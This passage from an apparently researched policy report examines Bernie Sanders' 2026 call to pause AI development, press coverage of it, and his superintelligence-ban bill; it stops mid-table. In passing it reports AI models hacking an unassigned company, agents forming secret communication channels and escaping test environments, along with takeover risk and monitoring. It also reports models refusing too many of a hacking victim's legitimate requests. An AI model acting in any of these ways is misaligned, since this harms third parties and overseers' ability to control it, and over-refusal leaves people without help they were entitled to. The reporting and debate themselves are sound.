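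Sanders then argued that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, society should not let them build more advanced products. This is a better argument than the one in the letter because it does not depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold in a company's policy. But Sanders overstated what the leaders had said. He quoted Amodei as saying AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control," which is a serious admission but not the same as saying Anthropic is losing control.

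Later that month, Sanders found an unusual ally in Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that both men called for stronger oversight of AI at the Pro-Human Assembly. Bannon's appearance suggests that concern about AI crosses party lines, although stronger oversight is a smaller demand than a pause. On 21 November, *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had called for a pause on frontier AI.

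Long before the letter, PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AI companies were in a "blind race." He argued that a pause would give people time to work out how to build and use the technology safely and how to regulate it.

### "Pause to do what?"

Sanders' September post also quoted Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a popular podcast about AI. Sanders called him "one knowledgeable writer" and used his description of how OpenAI's agents had "formed a secret communication channel" and sacrificed themselves for shared goals. By the next day, Patel had objected, writing on X that "pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover," according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Sanders had not said that Patel supported a pause, but readers could easily have assumed it.

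Patel was responding to the September post, not the August letter. He thought a pause might become important but wanted Sanders to explain its purpose, asking, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause shortly before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly design better and better successors. Developers could use the pause to make sure the systems about to begin this process were "well monitored, robustly aligned, and capable enough to align their successors."

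Patel argued that the value of a pause depends heavily on its timing. If the world pauses too early, he said, it may use up its willingness to stop before AI systems can do the most useful safety research. He also warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain and that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during it.

A pause could create a danger that AI researchers call a compute overhang. Suppose companies stop training new models for two years but continue to build data centers. When the pause ends or somebody breaks it, a developer can immediately use far more computing power than before. Capabilities might then jump instead of rising gradually, leaving less time to notice and correct problems.

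This danger exists only if companies keep building data centers. Sanders had separately proposed halting new data centers, which would reduce the overhang if Congress combined it with a pause on development. Companies might also invest less in data centers if they could not train new models. But Sanders did not make this argument in September, and researchers could still discover more efficient training methods during the pause.

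#### Answers to Patel's question

The letter implied that the companies should use the time to build safeguards, but Sanders did not say which ones. In September he said the pause would last until a new federal regulator had established safety rules. That gives the government a task during the pause but does not fully answer Patel's objection, because the regulator would still need a way to tell whether an advanced model is safe.

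Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a more specific answer on Patel's podcast, where he spoke as a private citizen. As Patel (2026) summarizes in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks companies should pause algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how they design and train models, until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets. Otherwise, in his view, China could steal an extremely capable system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

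Christiano estimated a one in three chance that, if nothing slowed development, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano saw a 50% chance of disaster if companies moved as fast as they could. In Mowshowitz's summary, the pause would last until both alignment and security were ready.

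Christiano was not responding to Sanders, and his proposal is narrower. He specified which work should stop and what the companies should do with the time. His security condition is fairly concrete, since a company can test its security by hiring experts to try to steal its weights. His alignment condition is much harder to meet. Christiano thought no current approach had better than even odds of allowing people to control a superintelligence, and he hoped AI systems would find a solution during the intelligence explosion. That partly supports Patel, because a long pause before such systems exist might not produce the solution.

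Supporters of a long pause think there is plenty to do without more capable AI. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, an older contribution to the debate, calls humanity "radically unprepared on a technical level" for AI smarter than people. Its author, whose views resemble those of MIRI cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants far more time to build up alignment research and develop AI whose workings are easier to understand. On this view, building more powerful models mainly uses up the time researchers need.

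#### Now or later

Some people want to pause only once AI reaches roughly human level. They believe that AI will not be catastrophically dangerous before then and that human-level AI will help with safety research. Dickens (2026) disagrees in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, written a month before the letter. Dickens accepts that international coordination on an early pause would be difficult but thinks a later one would be harder still. This is plausible, because companies and governments would have more to lose by stopping once AI could do most of people's work.

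The opposing argument is that a premature pause might not have enough public support to last. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) presents a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil under the quotation "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. On Kokotajlo's forecast, waiting for wider understanding could leave almost no time to act, but a pause in 2026 might come years before it would be most useful if Erdil is right.

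### Other countries

Another common objection is that an American pause would leave other countries free to continue. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, raised this objection on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) warned that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI was "a guarantee of leaving the US behind." He did not raise this objection to a temporary pause, which he thought might be necessary and might last for years. Zuckerberg went much further in his August essay, opposing any slowing of American models, even by a month.

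Sanders did not discuss foreign competitors in the letter. In his September post, he replied that a superintelligent AI beyond human control would be "humanity's problem" rather than an American or Chinese one, and that countries had to prevent it together. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published the same day, his office promised to seek international agreements and use policies such as export controls. Sanders had shown interest in cooperation before the letter; in June, Kashmir Reader reported that he was hosting AI scientists from the United States and China at the Capitol.

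His answer shows why every country might want an agreement, but not why all of them would stop. A government that fears superintelligence may still prefer its rivals to stop first, the same problem Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Sanders called on X for a global pause, but his bill would begin with a national one that ends once American rules are in place, so the objection would still apply until other countries agreed.

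In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project responds to an essay by Amodei, not to Sanders. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing.

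Under this plan, one country would pause as an opening offer, which it could withdraw. Lifland agrees with the critics that the United States cannot solve the problem alone, because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. The plan's weakness is that the United States would use up part of that lead before knowing whether China would cooperate.

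Nobody can be confident about China's response. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* calls it unclear but cites a speech in which Xi Jinping said that AI must be "secure and controllable" as some evidence that China takes AI security more seriously than the United States does. A speech is weak evidence of what China would do if it had a chance to take the lead. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it will need a global treaty. Sanders would find it hard to follow that advice while also using export controls against countries that continued development.

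### Triggers, enforcement and restart rules

Two days after the letter, TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* (2026) objected that a pause without measurable thresholds, independent oversight and clear rules for restarting might be too vague to enforce or too restrictive to sustain.

Sanders needed a way to tell whether companies had done what he asked, even if he could argue that a voluntary request needed no enforcement. On 3 September, his office said that none of the three companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their promises, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed partial pauses by then. Sanders may reasonably have considered those pauses too small, but the companies could reasonably disagree because he had never described what would be enough.

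Sanders' September proposal partly answered the objection by setting a condition for ending the pause. Critics then argued that the proposed ban on superintelligence was too broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Marcus thought the proposal was naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, and feared that authoritarians could exploit the rules.

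Del Schlangen wrote in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would also ban systems with traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors had said that current models could do this, so Schlangen argued that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use.

Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply to the complaint that superintelligence has no exact boundary. He argues that laws often cover categories that experts have to interpret, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a good answer to that complaint, but it does not address Schlangen's objection that the bill would cover too much even if the boundary were clear.

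Marcus suggested that Sanders and Casar borrow a rule from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The rule would let developers keep building narrow tools and systems well below the frontier, but they could build more capable and autonomous systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight.

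Aguirre's rule requires the developer to prove that a system is safe, so the government does not first have to prove that it is dangerous. It also protects much of the medical and commercial work that Londoño worried about. But someone would still have to decide how much assurance counts as "high," a problem critics had already found in OpenAI's policy.

At the panel where Hendrycks called for a pause, Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur, objected that a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state." That seems exaggerated for a short pause on the largest models, because a government could inspect the huge sites where companies train them without watching everyone who owns a computer. A long pause would be harder to enforce, because better methods could eventually let developers train dangerous models with much less equipment. Christiano's pause on algorithmic progress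 would be difficult to check from the start, since researchers can test some new ideas on a small scale.

Other critics worry that a pause might never end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Grace (2026) considers this unlikely because people would not forget such a valuable technology. Grace compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out for fear of never being warm again. Like several other supporters of a pause, Grace was writing about AI development in general, not about Sanders. The comparison works for someone who already believes AI is an emergency, but Londoño saw the summer's incidents as problems companies could fix while they kept building.

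## How news media in the United States and abroad reported the letter

Sanders gave the letter to Axios first, and much of the coverage over the next two days followed Axios' account. Axios treated the letter mainly as election-year politics. It wrote that Sanders was "upping the ante on the AI industry" before the November elections and influencing how some candidates talked about AI, and said he had little chance of passing a law. The political context was useful, but Axios did not examine his evidence. It reported that models at all three companies "went rogue," although testers had mistakenly given the Anthropic and Meta models internet access. It also did not say whether it had asked the companies for comment.

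The New York Times asked the AI companies for comment but got no substantive answer. It also covered Sanders' letter alongside those House Democrats sent the same day, which gave readers a better sense of how many lawmakers were worried, since Sanders had signed alone. Axios, the Daily Wire and the Washington Examiner did not mention the House letters.

### "Nationwide," "total" and "advanced"

Sanders wrote only "Pause AI development," but several outlets added a scope. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026) relied on Axios, but neither Axios nor Sanders had used the word "nationwide." A nationwide pause would cover Google and every smaller American developer, but Sanders wrote to three companies.

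The Examiner also said that Sanders and his colleagues would introduce legislation to pause AI development if the companies did not act. Sanders had threatened action in the letter without saying what kind. The Examiner's guess was close, because in September he announced a bill that would begin with a national pause. The Examiner also described the sovereign wealth fund he had proposed earlier. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, the fund would pay dividends to the public, and a seven-member commission could vote the shares to block company decisions.

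*Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Total Pause in All AI Development* (Bolt, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall, went further than the Examiner. "Total" is a fair inference because the demand stated no exceptions, but "all" is harder to defend because Sanders did not ask every developer to stop. Two sentences after demanding the pause, he told the executives to stop building "machines that humans cannot control," which suggests he was mostly thinking of the most capable models.

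TechRepublic, by contrast, reported that Sanders wanted a pause on "advanced" AI. That is probably closer to what he meant, but he did not write it. The difference matters because the Cato Institute's objection, that a pause would hold back medicine and farming, is much stronger against a total pause than against one limited to frontier models.

NewsBusters reported a condition for ending the pause that Sanders had not set. Bannister (2026) wrote in *Senator Sanders Warns Tech Giants* that if the companies did not pause until they had the technology under control, Congress would force them to.

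Sanders had also referred to "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate," which Bannister, the Examiner, the Daily Wire and several foreign outlets changed to Congress. This change makes the threat sound more definite than it was. A group of senators can question or criticize a company on its own, but a mandatory pause would require a law, which the House would also have to pass. The headline of TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026) was closer to the letter, with its warning of "Senate action."

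### The companies' promises

The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, published the most useful correction. Berkemeyer's *Bernie Sanders Demands Companies ‘Pause AI Development’ ‘In The Interest Of Humanity’* quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge and added that the company had withdrawn it in February, a fact Sanders had left out. The article did not mention the similar change that Meta made in April.

Berkemeyer also noted that Sanders had not said what Congress would do, and that pausing development of the models went much further than his earlier proposal to halt data center construction. The article contrasted his demand with the Trump administration's emphasis on American leadership and competition with China.

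Other outlets described the promises more loosely. Axios summarized them as commitments to stop or pause if AI became "too risky to safely control." The Washington Examiner used the phrase "too tricky to control" and described the promises as statements by the companies' chief executives. Both outlets left out the specific conditions that each company had attached to its promise.

Sanders had encouraged this reading in a post on X, which Bolt reproduced. He wrote that AI leaders had pledged to pause "if they could no longer safely control it." Anyone who relied on the post instead of the letter would have had no reason to mention thresholds.

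The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) explained that the promises depended on the companies' internal risk thresholds and that a senator's letter could not trigger them. But it treated all three promises as current, when only OpenAI's was still in force as Sanders quoted it. This undermines its conclusion that he had found "the one argument the labs cannot wave away as technophobia," because Anthropic could reply that it had openly replaced its pledge months earlier.

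The Next Web also noticed a tension in the letter that most of the coverage overlooked. Sanders had cited the AI companies' employees as allies, but the employees had argued that no company could risk slowing down alone. That is a stronger argument against a pause by one company than against a pause by three leading companies.

Several outlets, including Axios, Berkemeyer and The Next Web, mentioned the employees' statement but not that Amodei had signed it, which Fortune had reported in July. The omission matters because Amodei was one of the three people Sanders was asking to pause, and by signing he had already endorsed preparations for a slowdown.

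### The viruses and the break-ins

Some of the worst errors concerned Sanders' evidence. Bolt wrote that he had warned of new "computer viruses," although later in the article it quoted the passage in which he connected the viruses to bioweapons. The Washington Examiner did better, reporting that the scientists were from Stanford and that the viruses had infected bacterial cells. It gave more detail than Sanders had, but did not add that such viruses pose no threat to people.

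The Examiner was less careful about Meta. It wrote that one of the company's models had reached the internet "on its own accord," although Meta had said that a misconfigured test gave the model access.

Bannister wrongly blamed both the viruses and the hacking on "rogue AI users." Scientists designed the viruses in a published study, and the hacking was done by OpenAI's models, which attacked a company that no one had told them to attack. The mistake changes Sanders' argument, because misuse is usually addressed by restricting or punishing users, whereas he wanted developers to stop because they could not control their own models.

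Bolt also argued with Sanders, although Townhall filed the piece under news. Bolt considers AI a morally neutral tool whose benefits probably outweigh its risks, and thinks the United States should lead its development instead of surrendering that position to China. Bolt added that frightening predictions from AI executives attract attention and investment, so the industry has an incentive to make them. This is a reasonable caution about some of the people Sanders cited, but it does not explain away the break-ins, since Hugging Face, a victim, made the first public report of one of them.

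### Coverage abroad

Outside the United States, two outlets based their reports on a video of Sanders reading the letter aloud. In India, ThePrint's *Bernie Sanders calls on Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg to halt AI development* (2026) summarized the letter accurately and named the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, whom Sanders had not named. But it gave only Sanders' side and did not cover the companies' reactions or the chances of legislation.

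In Mexico, Aristegui Noticias' *'Evento cataclísmico'* (2026) gave Amodei's name as "Motai," probably a mistake in transcribing the video. It correctly identified the new viruses as bacteriophages but attributed that detail to Sanders, who had not mentioned it. It also reported that he wanted companies to stop developing frontier models and strengthen their safety measures. This is a sensible interpretation, but the letter contains neither the term "frontier models" nor a request for particular measures. Unlike most of the coverage, the article included an expert's analysis of the warnings.

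RT en Español, the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish-language service, made the most serious error about OpenAI. Its article *Todavía no es tarde para evitar un desastre* (2026) reported that Astra was involved in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI had therefore stopped developing it. Astra had no part in the attack, and OpenAI had stopped only some of the work on Astra. RT also wrongly called Sanders a Democrat and wrote that he had threatened "legislative sanctions," a phrase he did not use.

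The Russian cybersecurity site SecurityLab followed the letter more closely. Antipov (2026), in *«Цифровое ядерное оружие» у нас на столе*, led with the comparison to digital nuclear weapons and explained each company's promise. In the headline, Sanders demands that the companies stop development, but the article begins with a demand to slow the race and ends with a request not to develop AI at such a pace. Readers could conclude that he wanted a slowdown, which is closer than a pause to what some of the companies were already offering.

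Two outlets covered the letter alongside the essay Zuckerberg published the same day. In the United Arab Emirates, The National contrasted Sanders' call for "appropriate action" with Zuckerberg's promotion of superintelligence. Combs' headline refers to the dangers of "unregulated" AI, although Sanders had asked the companies to stop voluntarily and his letter proposed no regulation.

The Italian outlet Formiche.net used the same contrast to ask whether the United States could risk slowing down while China was moving fast. Zazoom's *Le visioni di Sanders e Zuckerberg sull’AI* (2026) reproduces the opening of its article, and Decode39's *Sanders, Zuckerberg and the China variable in America’s AI debate* is a nearly identical English version. Sanders' letter did have a gap on China. But Formiche was wrong to say that neither man had addressed the question openly, because Zuckerberg had argued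 that even a month's delay could help foreign competitors take the lead. It also wrongly reported that Sanders had sent separate letters to the three executives, when he had sent one letter to all of them.

In China, the financial news site Wallstreetcn covered the politics more fully. In *美参议员桑德斯致信OpenAI、Anthropic和Meta*, Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) described the letter and the House Democrats' request for hearings as pressure on two fronts. Bao took both as signs that progressives now cared about the pace of AI development itself, not only side issues such as where to build data centers. The article did not mention the detailed questions House Democrats had sent to Anthropic and OpenAI.

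Bao also reported, as few others did, that Altman and Amodei had signed an open letter in June urging Congress to create safeguards for handling synthetic DNA and RNA. This is relevant to Sanders' worry about bioweapons, because someone who designs a virus with AI still needs the physical genetic material to make it. The article is less reliable on other points. It appears to count the employees' statement twice, as a petition and as an earlier open letter, and it describes Meta's and OpenAI's promises as if they had the same condition.

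### Original reporting and repetition

The table shows what each foreign outlet seems to have relied on. It treats the two Italian versions as one article.

| Outlet | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Ya Libnan's *Sen. Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), Lebanon | Axios, almost word for word |
| RT en Español, Russia | Apparently Axios, with a link to the letter |
| The Next Web, Europe | Axios, with its own analysis |
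| Wallstreetcn (Bao), China | Axios and other news reports |
| ThePrint, India | Sanders' video |
| Aristegui Noticias, Mexico | Sanders' video, with an expert's analysis |
| SecurityLab (Antipov), Russia | The letter |
| Formiche.net (Zazoom, Decode39), Italy | Its own comparison of the letter and Zuckerberg's essay |
| The National (Combs), United Arab Emirates | A comparison of the letter and Zuckerberg's essay |

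Four of the nine foreign outlets drew heavily on Axios. Ya Libnan, The Next Web and Wallstreetcn credited it. RT did not, but its opening sentence is close to a translation of Axios' first sentence, and the passages it quoted from the letter also appear in Axios. Another three outlets mostly retold what Sanders had written or read aloud. The original material abroad was mainly commentary, with little new reporting.

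Repetition can also make one outlet's judgment look like a consensus. The Next Web and Bao both repeated Axios's judgment that Sanders had little chance of passing a law. The judgment was plausible, but neither outlet had checked it with members of Congress.

### The Anthropic quotation in Wallstreetcn

Bao also quoted Anthropic as responding that, with better monitoring and continued investment in alignment research, "such risks can be overcome." Because the article is about Sanders' letter, the quote looks like a reply to him, but he never publicly received one.

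The Anthropic quotation in Bao's article is a Chinese translation of part of the last sentence of the company's 30 July post about its own security incidents, published 11 days before Sanders' letter. Bao placed it directly after a sentence about the break-ins, so the article does not claim that Anthropic was replying to Sanders. But Bao gave no date or source for the quotation, and a reader could easily mistake it for a reply.

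The translation also made Anthropic sound more confident. Anthropic had written that the facts of its three cases gave it "cautious optimism" that the risk could be overcome, but Bao left out those words.

Bao also broadened the claim by placing it right after a sentence that covered OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic. Anthropic was writing about its own incidents, and in the same post it stressed how they differed from OpenAI's. It had not said that better monitoring and more alignment research would be enough to prevent a breakout from a sealed environment like the one at OpenAI.

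## Sanders' bill and the reaction in Congress and the White House

On 3 September, 24 days after the letter, Sanders followed up his threat of Senate action by announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Greg Casar. They introduced the full bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence, pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has set safety rules, and make violations punishable by prison. According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

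### The permanent ban

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. Their first summary included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill itself covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

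The narrower wording may make little practical difference, because it is close to OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify. If Congress passed the bill, the government might immediately have to decide whether a product already on sale was illegal.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, and a system needs only one to be illegal. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe five of them:

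- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even for internal use. A ban only on releases would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, which all happened during testing.

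But, as Del Schlangen objected, the list describes much of today's AI. The sponsors say current models can hack and automate research, and chatbots can already write a convincing lie. If the government applied the list literally, it would permanently ban many of the models that the bill is supposed only to pause, and the new department would have few advanced systems left to approve. According to the September summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might then keep a model by training those capabilities out of it, though it would be hard to remove a model's hacking skills without also making it worse at ordinary programming.

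### The pause and the new department

The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, or individual calculations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The amount of computation is easier to check than a model's intelligence, and the threshold exempts smaller systems. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

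A post on X that Marcus reproduced said instead that the bill would pause "all AI development in the United States." It had 309,000 views, almost three times as many as Sanders' post next to it.

The threshold is still only a rough guide to danger because it is based on the size of a training run. A company with better methods could build a model that falls below the threshold but is more capable than an older one above it.

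The pause would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress would not need to vote again. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, incorrectly reported that the pause would last until Congress established safety rules.

These conditions fill the largest gap in the letter, but they depend more on the government's progress than on the technology. A president who disliked the pause could appoint a secretary who quickly approved lenient rules. Slow hiring could prolong the pause for reasons unrelated to safety. The department would have an advisory board of AI experts, but neither the announcement nor the first summary explains how it should decide that a model is safe enough. Part of Dwarkesh Patel's objection, that Sanders had not explained what a pause was for, therefore remains unanswered.

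Stan explains that once the pause ended, companies would need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Casar argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk.

### Penalties and other countries

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty," which usually means the government dissolves a company or takes away its right to operate.

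Schlangen also objected in Reason that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations. People act recklessly when they ignore a serious risk they know about, even if they do not intend the result. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a researcher might create a forbidden system without meaning to. A prosecutor would presumably still have to prove that the researcher knew of the risk, but this might not be difficult because companies have published so many warnings about their own models.

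Sanders' letter did not mention other countries, but the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. In an interview with the Associated Press, Sanders answered with a Cold War comparison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes him as saying that Ronald Reagan was "smart enough" to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that "we can do that again now."

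The comparison supports negotiating with China, but it does not support pausing first. Reagan kept building American missiles while he waited for a treaty, whereas the bill's pause would begin before any agreement.

### What the bill settles

The bill is much more specific than the letter, as the table shows.

| | Letter, 10 August | Bill, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pause | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Any developer of advanced AI in the United States |
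| What they must pause | "AI development" | Work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations |
| What ends the pause | Not stated | A fully staffed department that has set clear rules |
| What happens if they refuse | Unspecified action by senators | Prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Other countries | Not mentioned | The United States seeks an international ban |

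Sanders based the demand in his letter on the companies' own promises to stop at dangerous thresholds, but his bill goes well beyond those promises. His office presented it as a way to hold the companies "to their words." However, none of the promises he quoted included a permanent ban on superintelligence, and each company had attached its own conditions to stopping. The bill's pause would apply even if a company had met every condition in its policy.

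### The claim about "meaningful steps"

When Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced the bill, it claimed that none of the three companies had "taken meaningful steps to back up these words." It did not mention the partial pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in August.

The claim is wrong about OpenAI, whose partial pause and costly new monitoring were meaningful steps, though short of a halt. Sanders' office could have made the stronger complaint that OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run and had judged its own safeguards.

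Anthropic no longer had a pledge to keep, but it had still held back its riskier training while it built better safeguards. The old pledge would have required much the same if the company had fallen behind on safety procedures. The claim is fair in Meta's case, since Meta had announced no pause.

Both pauses fell far short of what the bill would have required, which was for the companies to stop all work on advanced models and wait for the department's rules. But the announcement did not mention that either company had stopped anything.

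### Support and opposition in Congress

Congress had not passed the Senate bill, S. 5493, by 25 November, when Sanders was again urging lawmakers to pause advanced AI development. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

S. 5493 is separate from the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sanders introduced on 25 March and the Senate referred to its Commerce Committee. That bill would stop new data center construction until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence." If Congress passed both bills, companies could argue that the ban on superintelligence met this condition and that they could resume construction. That would weaken one defense of the pause, which is that halting data center construction would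 keep computing power from accumulating during the pause.

Cappelletti thought the bill faced "long odds" because Republicans controlled Congress and lawmakers had struggled to agree even on more modest rules. The week before, Sanders had tried to win over other lawmakers by inviting them to a briefing with AI experts. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives considered the ban a top priority for Congress and for possible Democratic presidential candidates. Sanders told Wu that candidates had "got to start talking about it now."

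Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had signed House letters about the break-ins. In a statement quoted by Roll Call on the day the sponsors introduced the bill, he called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" but did not endorse the ban or the pause. His proposal would be easier for both governments to accept, since it would let them continue developing more powerful AI.

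Speaker Mike Johnson opposed an emergency moratorium on 13 September, after Sanders and Casar announced the bill but before they published its text. He objected to Congress imposing a halt, not to companies choosing to stop, so he might have objected less to the voluntary pause that Sanders' letter requested.

Outside Congress, some AI company employees supported the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the most likely outcome of current development was "an existential catastrophe for humanity." He said he was not speaking for his employer.

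These endorsements qualify Peter Wildeford's remark in July that AI company employees did not want a pause, but do not show that most employees changed their minds. More than 1,200 had signed the earlier statement on pacing, while Cappelletti wrote only that "a number" of current employees and experts backed the bill.

Even some groups worried about superintelligence did not fully support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach." Earlier in September, he had urged the United States and China to make an enforceable and verifiable deal on AI. Marcus opposed the permanent ban but saw "a lot to like" in the proposal and agreed that the country needed an AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023.

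### The White House position

President Trump treats AI mainly as a race the United States must win. He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Roll Call, he also said he would call the technology "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he added, and he promised to preserve what he described as a large American lead over China.

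Trump was talking about AI in general, not about Sanders' letter or the bill, but his position is hard to reconcile with either. A pause would give up some of the lead he promised to keep, and he had resisted calls for more oversight even from executives such as Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Trump also used "superintelligence" as a new name for all AI, while Sanders and Casar want to ban only systems that surpass people or have dangerous abilities. The two sides could therefore argue about "superintelligence" while meaning different technologies.

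Sanders told the Associated Press that Trump had "very little understanding" of the issue and worried mostly about the economic effects of a slowdown. He still urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week, on limits including a ban on superintelligence.

The administration had already intervened in the AI industry, though. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 in June after talks with the administration.

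#### The Warner letter

Five Democratic senators criticized this approach on 4 August, six days before Sanders sent his letter. Mark Warner of Virginia, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Chris Coons of Delaware, Mark Kelly of Arizona and Adam Schiff of California wrote to three cabinet secretaries and several White House officials. They said they want clear and predictable rules, but they did not ask for a pause (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

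Like Sanders, the senators cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and wrote that the government "cannot be passive" as such abilities emerge. But they wanted to protect the American lead in AI. They feared that sudden and unexplained restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models, and reported that one Chinese AI company's stock price had roughly doubled after Anthropic's models went offline. They also noted that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack, because American models refused too many of its requests.

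As this last example shows, safeguards that stop a model from helping attackers can also stop it from helping their victims, who may turn to a foreign model instead. Sanders' bill would limit American developers much more than the June restrictions did, so the senators' concern about Chinese competition would apply to it even more strongly.

The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers within 30 days. The questions included what standards the government uses to restrict a model's development or release, which agencies decide, and how a company can appeal. The senators also wanted a law to replace the case-by-case approach. The administration already had a voluntary system under Executive Order 14409 for reviewing frontier models before release, but the senators said many questions about it remained.

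Their letter shows that other Democrats were already asking for binding rules on AI, though with different goals from Sanders'. They wrote it before he wrote his, so it was not a response to him or a sign of support for a pause.

### The Democrats' demands in November

On 24 November Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies' most powerful models could not be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, according to Mills (2026) in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Researchers had not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models. Some of the sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

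The warning was better evidence for Sanders than much of what he had cited in August, because it was about the companies' most advanced models and came from people close to the work. But it was harder to check than the public reports on the break-ins, since outsiders could not examine the models or the tests. Both companies had acknowledged safety challenges and indicated they were willing to slow some of their work.

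Four senators called for action the next day, but only Sanders asked for a pause.

| Senator | Demand |
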